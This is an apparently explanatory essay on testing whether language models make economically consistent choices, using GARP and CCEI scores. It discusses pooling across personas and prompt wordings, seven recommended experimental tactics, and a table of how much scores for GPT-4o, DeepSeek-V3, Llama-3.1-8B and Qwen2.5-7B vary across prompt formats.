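The conflict comes from two of the four choices. At prices (1, 2), the B persona spent 100 on (0, 50) when (50, 0) would have cost 50. At prices (2, 1), the A persona spent 100 on (50, 0) when (0, 50) would have cost 50. If one chooser had made both decisions, the first would reveal a strict preference for (0, 50) over (50, 0), and the second would reveal the reverse. The contradiction disappears only when the budgets shrink by half.

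The result also depends on which persona answers which question. If the A persona had answered only at (1, 2) and the B persona only at (2, 1), the pooled choices would have been (100, 0) and (0, 100), with a CCEI of 1. Swapping the questions would have given a CCEI of 0.5. The personas' tastes are the same in both cases, so the pooled score reflects how the questions were assigned as much as anything about the model.

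Economists face this problem with people too. *It's complicated* (2026), which tests whether preferences are stable between singles and couples, requires each single person's own choices to satisfy GARP but allows any two people to have different revealed preferences at the same prices. When a persona changes what the chooser is supposed to want, the choices made under each persona should likewise be tested separately for consistency.

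The price framing experiment reworded the prices without changing the budgets or the chooser, so a violation between choices made under the two wordings would be a genuine inconsistency. Such a violation can exist even when the choices under each wording score perfectly on their own. For example, a model might split its points equally between the goods under one wording and buy equal quantities under the other. Calculating a separate CCEI for each wording would miss the violation.

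Some changes are harder to classify. An instruction to "maximize your payoff" sets a goal, so a model that allocates differently without it may only be following instructions. A faithful translation should not change preferences, but a phrase that sounds more cautious in the new language might. Larger stakes leave the goods and the chooser unchanged, so pooling choices across stakes is fair in principle, but it reveals little. With the 2023 range of exchange rates, multiplying the stakes by ten or more makes every small-stakes bundle affordable under every large-stakes budget and leaves no large-stakes bundle strictly affordable at small stakes, so choices at one level cannot contradict choices at the other.

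Even where pooling is fair, it can lower the CCEI by itself because it creates more pairs of choices that could produce a violation. Two runs of 25 tasks contain 300 pairs each, but the 50 pooled choices contain 1,225. The pooled CCEI can therefore never be higher than the lower of the two original scores. A researcher should compare it with the score from pooling two runs that used the same wording and the same budgets. Only a score lower than that would show an effect of the paraphrase.

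Pooling can also miss a change in choices between wordings. Suppose a model chooses (120, 40) under one wording and (80, 60) under another, both at prices (0.5, 1). Both bundles cost exactly 100, so GARP allows the two choices because the chooser might be indifferent between them. The weak axiom is stricter and rules them out. A simpler check is to compare the points the model allocates to each good under the two wordings.

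### Seven tactics for running the experiments

Researchers have not agreed on a standard setup. Among the 12 published experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed, three used a temperature of 0, five used 1, one used 0.7 and two tried several values. Four described a hypothetical payment and six did not. To make results easier to compare with each other and with human experiments, they recommend seven tactics:

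1. Use the default temperature and fix the random seed.
2. Avoid personas unless the research question requires them.
3. Describe the usual payment scheme.
4. Include examples and comprehension questions, especially for complex tasks.
5. Use multi-turn dialogue when there are several questions.
6. Let the model answer freely instead of choosing from a list.
7. Report the proportion of invalid answers.

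The last tactic has no real downside and would fix a known gap in published studies. Leaving out personas also makes sense when studying the model's default behaviour. The other tactics involve trade-offs.

Running each model at its default temperature reproduces what many users get, but defaults differ between models, so a comparison of two models also compares two temperatures. This difference matters little for average CCEIs but could matter for violation rates. A worked example can explain the task, but it can also suggest an answer. Comprehension questions are safer because they can check whether a model understands the payoffs without showing it a sample allocation, provided the researcher does not supply the answers. The payment scheme made little difference to the scores, so the main reason to include one is to match the instructions given to human participants.

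The recommendations on dialogue and answer format deserve the closest scrutiny, because these features changed the scores most. Wang and colleagues justify them partly on grounds unrelated to the scores: people in experiments usually decide one question at a time, and a list may prompt a model to recall similar lists from its training data or to guess the purpose of the experiment. But they also recommend these formats because the alternatives lower some models' scores. That criterion is reasonable for studying what a model can do at its best, but circular for studying how consistent it is, because it selects the conditions under which the model looks consistent.

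The recommended setup may also test models under the wrong conditions for practical use. A shopping assistant often chooses from a list, and a program may send a model many decisions in one prompt to save money. The recommended setup doesn't show how far Qwen's risk score falls when many decisions are in a single prompt.

### One protocol or a range?

Researchers could instead vary several features of the setup and report how much the scores change. A simple version of this is already possible with the published results.

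| Model | Domain | Recommended setup | Lowest of three formats | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | Social | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Social | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.112 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Social | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.241 |
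| Qwen2.5-7B | Social | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.105 |

*Calculated from the average CCEIs in Wang and colleagues. The formats are the baseline, 21 listed options and all tasks in one prompt.*

In the social tasks, Qwen and GPT-4o both score 0.994 under the recommended setup, but their ranges are 0.105 and 0.006, respectively. The score alone gives no reason to prefer one model to the other for that kind of decision.

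Wang and colleagues instead summarise sensitivity as the share of comparisons that are statistically significant. That measure counts a rise of 0.001 in DeepSeek-V3's score the same as a fall of 0.241 in Qwen's, so it is a poor substitute for reporting the size of each change.

The existing studies tested these formats one at a time, but a crossed design would test every combination. Two price wordings, two answer formats and two dialogue types make eight setups. With 100 runs of 25 tasks per setup, each model would make 20,000 decisions in each domain. With 25 runs per setup, it would make 5,000, twice as many as in a single condition of the existing studies. Twenty-five runs should be enough for models with stable scores, though small models might need more.

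A range can also mislead, because it can only widen as researchers add setups, and a deliberately confusing prompt could lower almost any model's score. Andrews suggests letting a second model propose new choice problems based on earlier results. Using this method to search for bad prompts would help researchers find weaknesses, but the lowest score would then depend on how long they searched. To compare models, they would need to choose the setups in advance, use the same ones for every model, and publish each average alongside the range. They would also need a random benchmark for each answer format.

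A study can combine the two approaches by using the setup that Wang and colleagues recommend as a common reference point, which keeps it comparable with human experiments, and then running a fixed set of variations around it. If two models keep the same order in every variation, their ranking does not depend on which of those setups is used. If the order changes, as it did for Qwen and Llama, the study should report which model scored higher in each setup instead of naming one as more rational.
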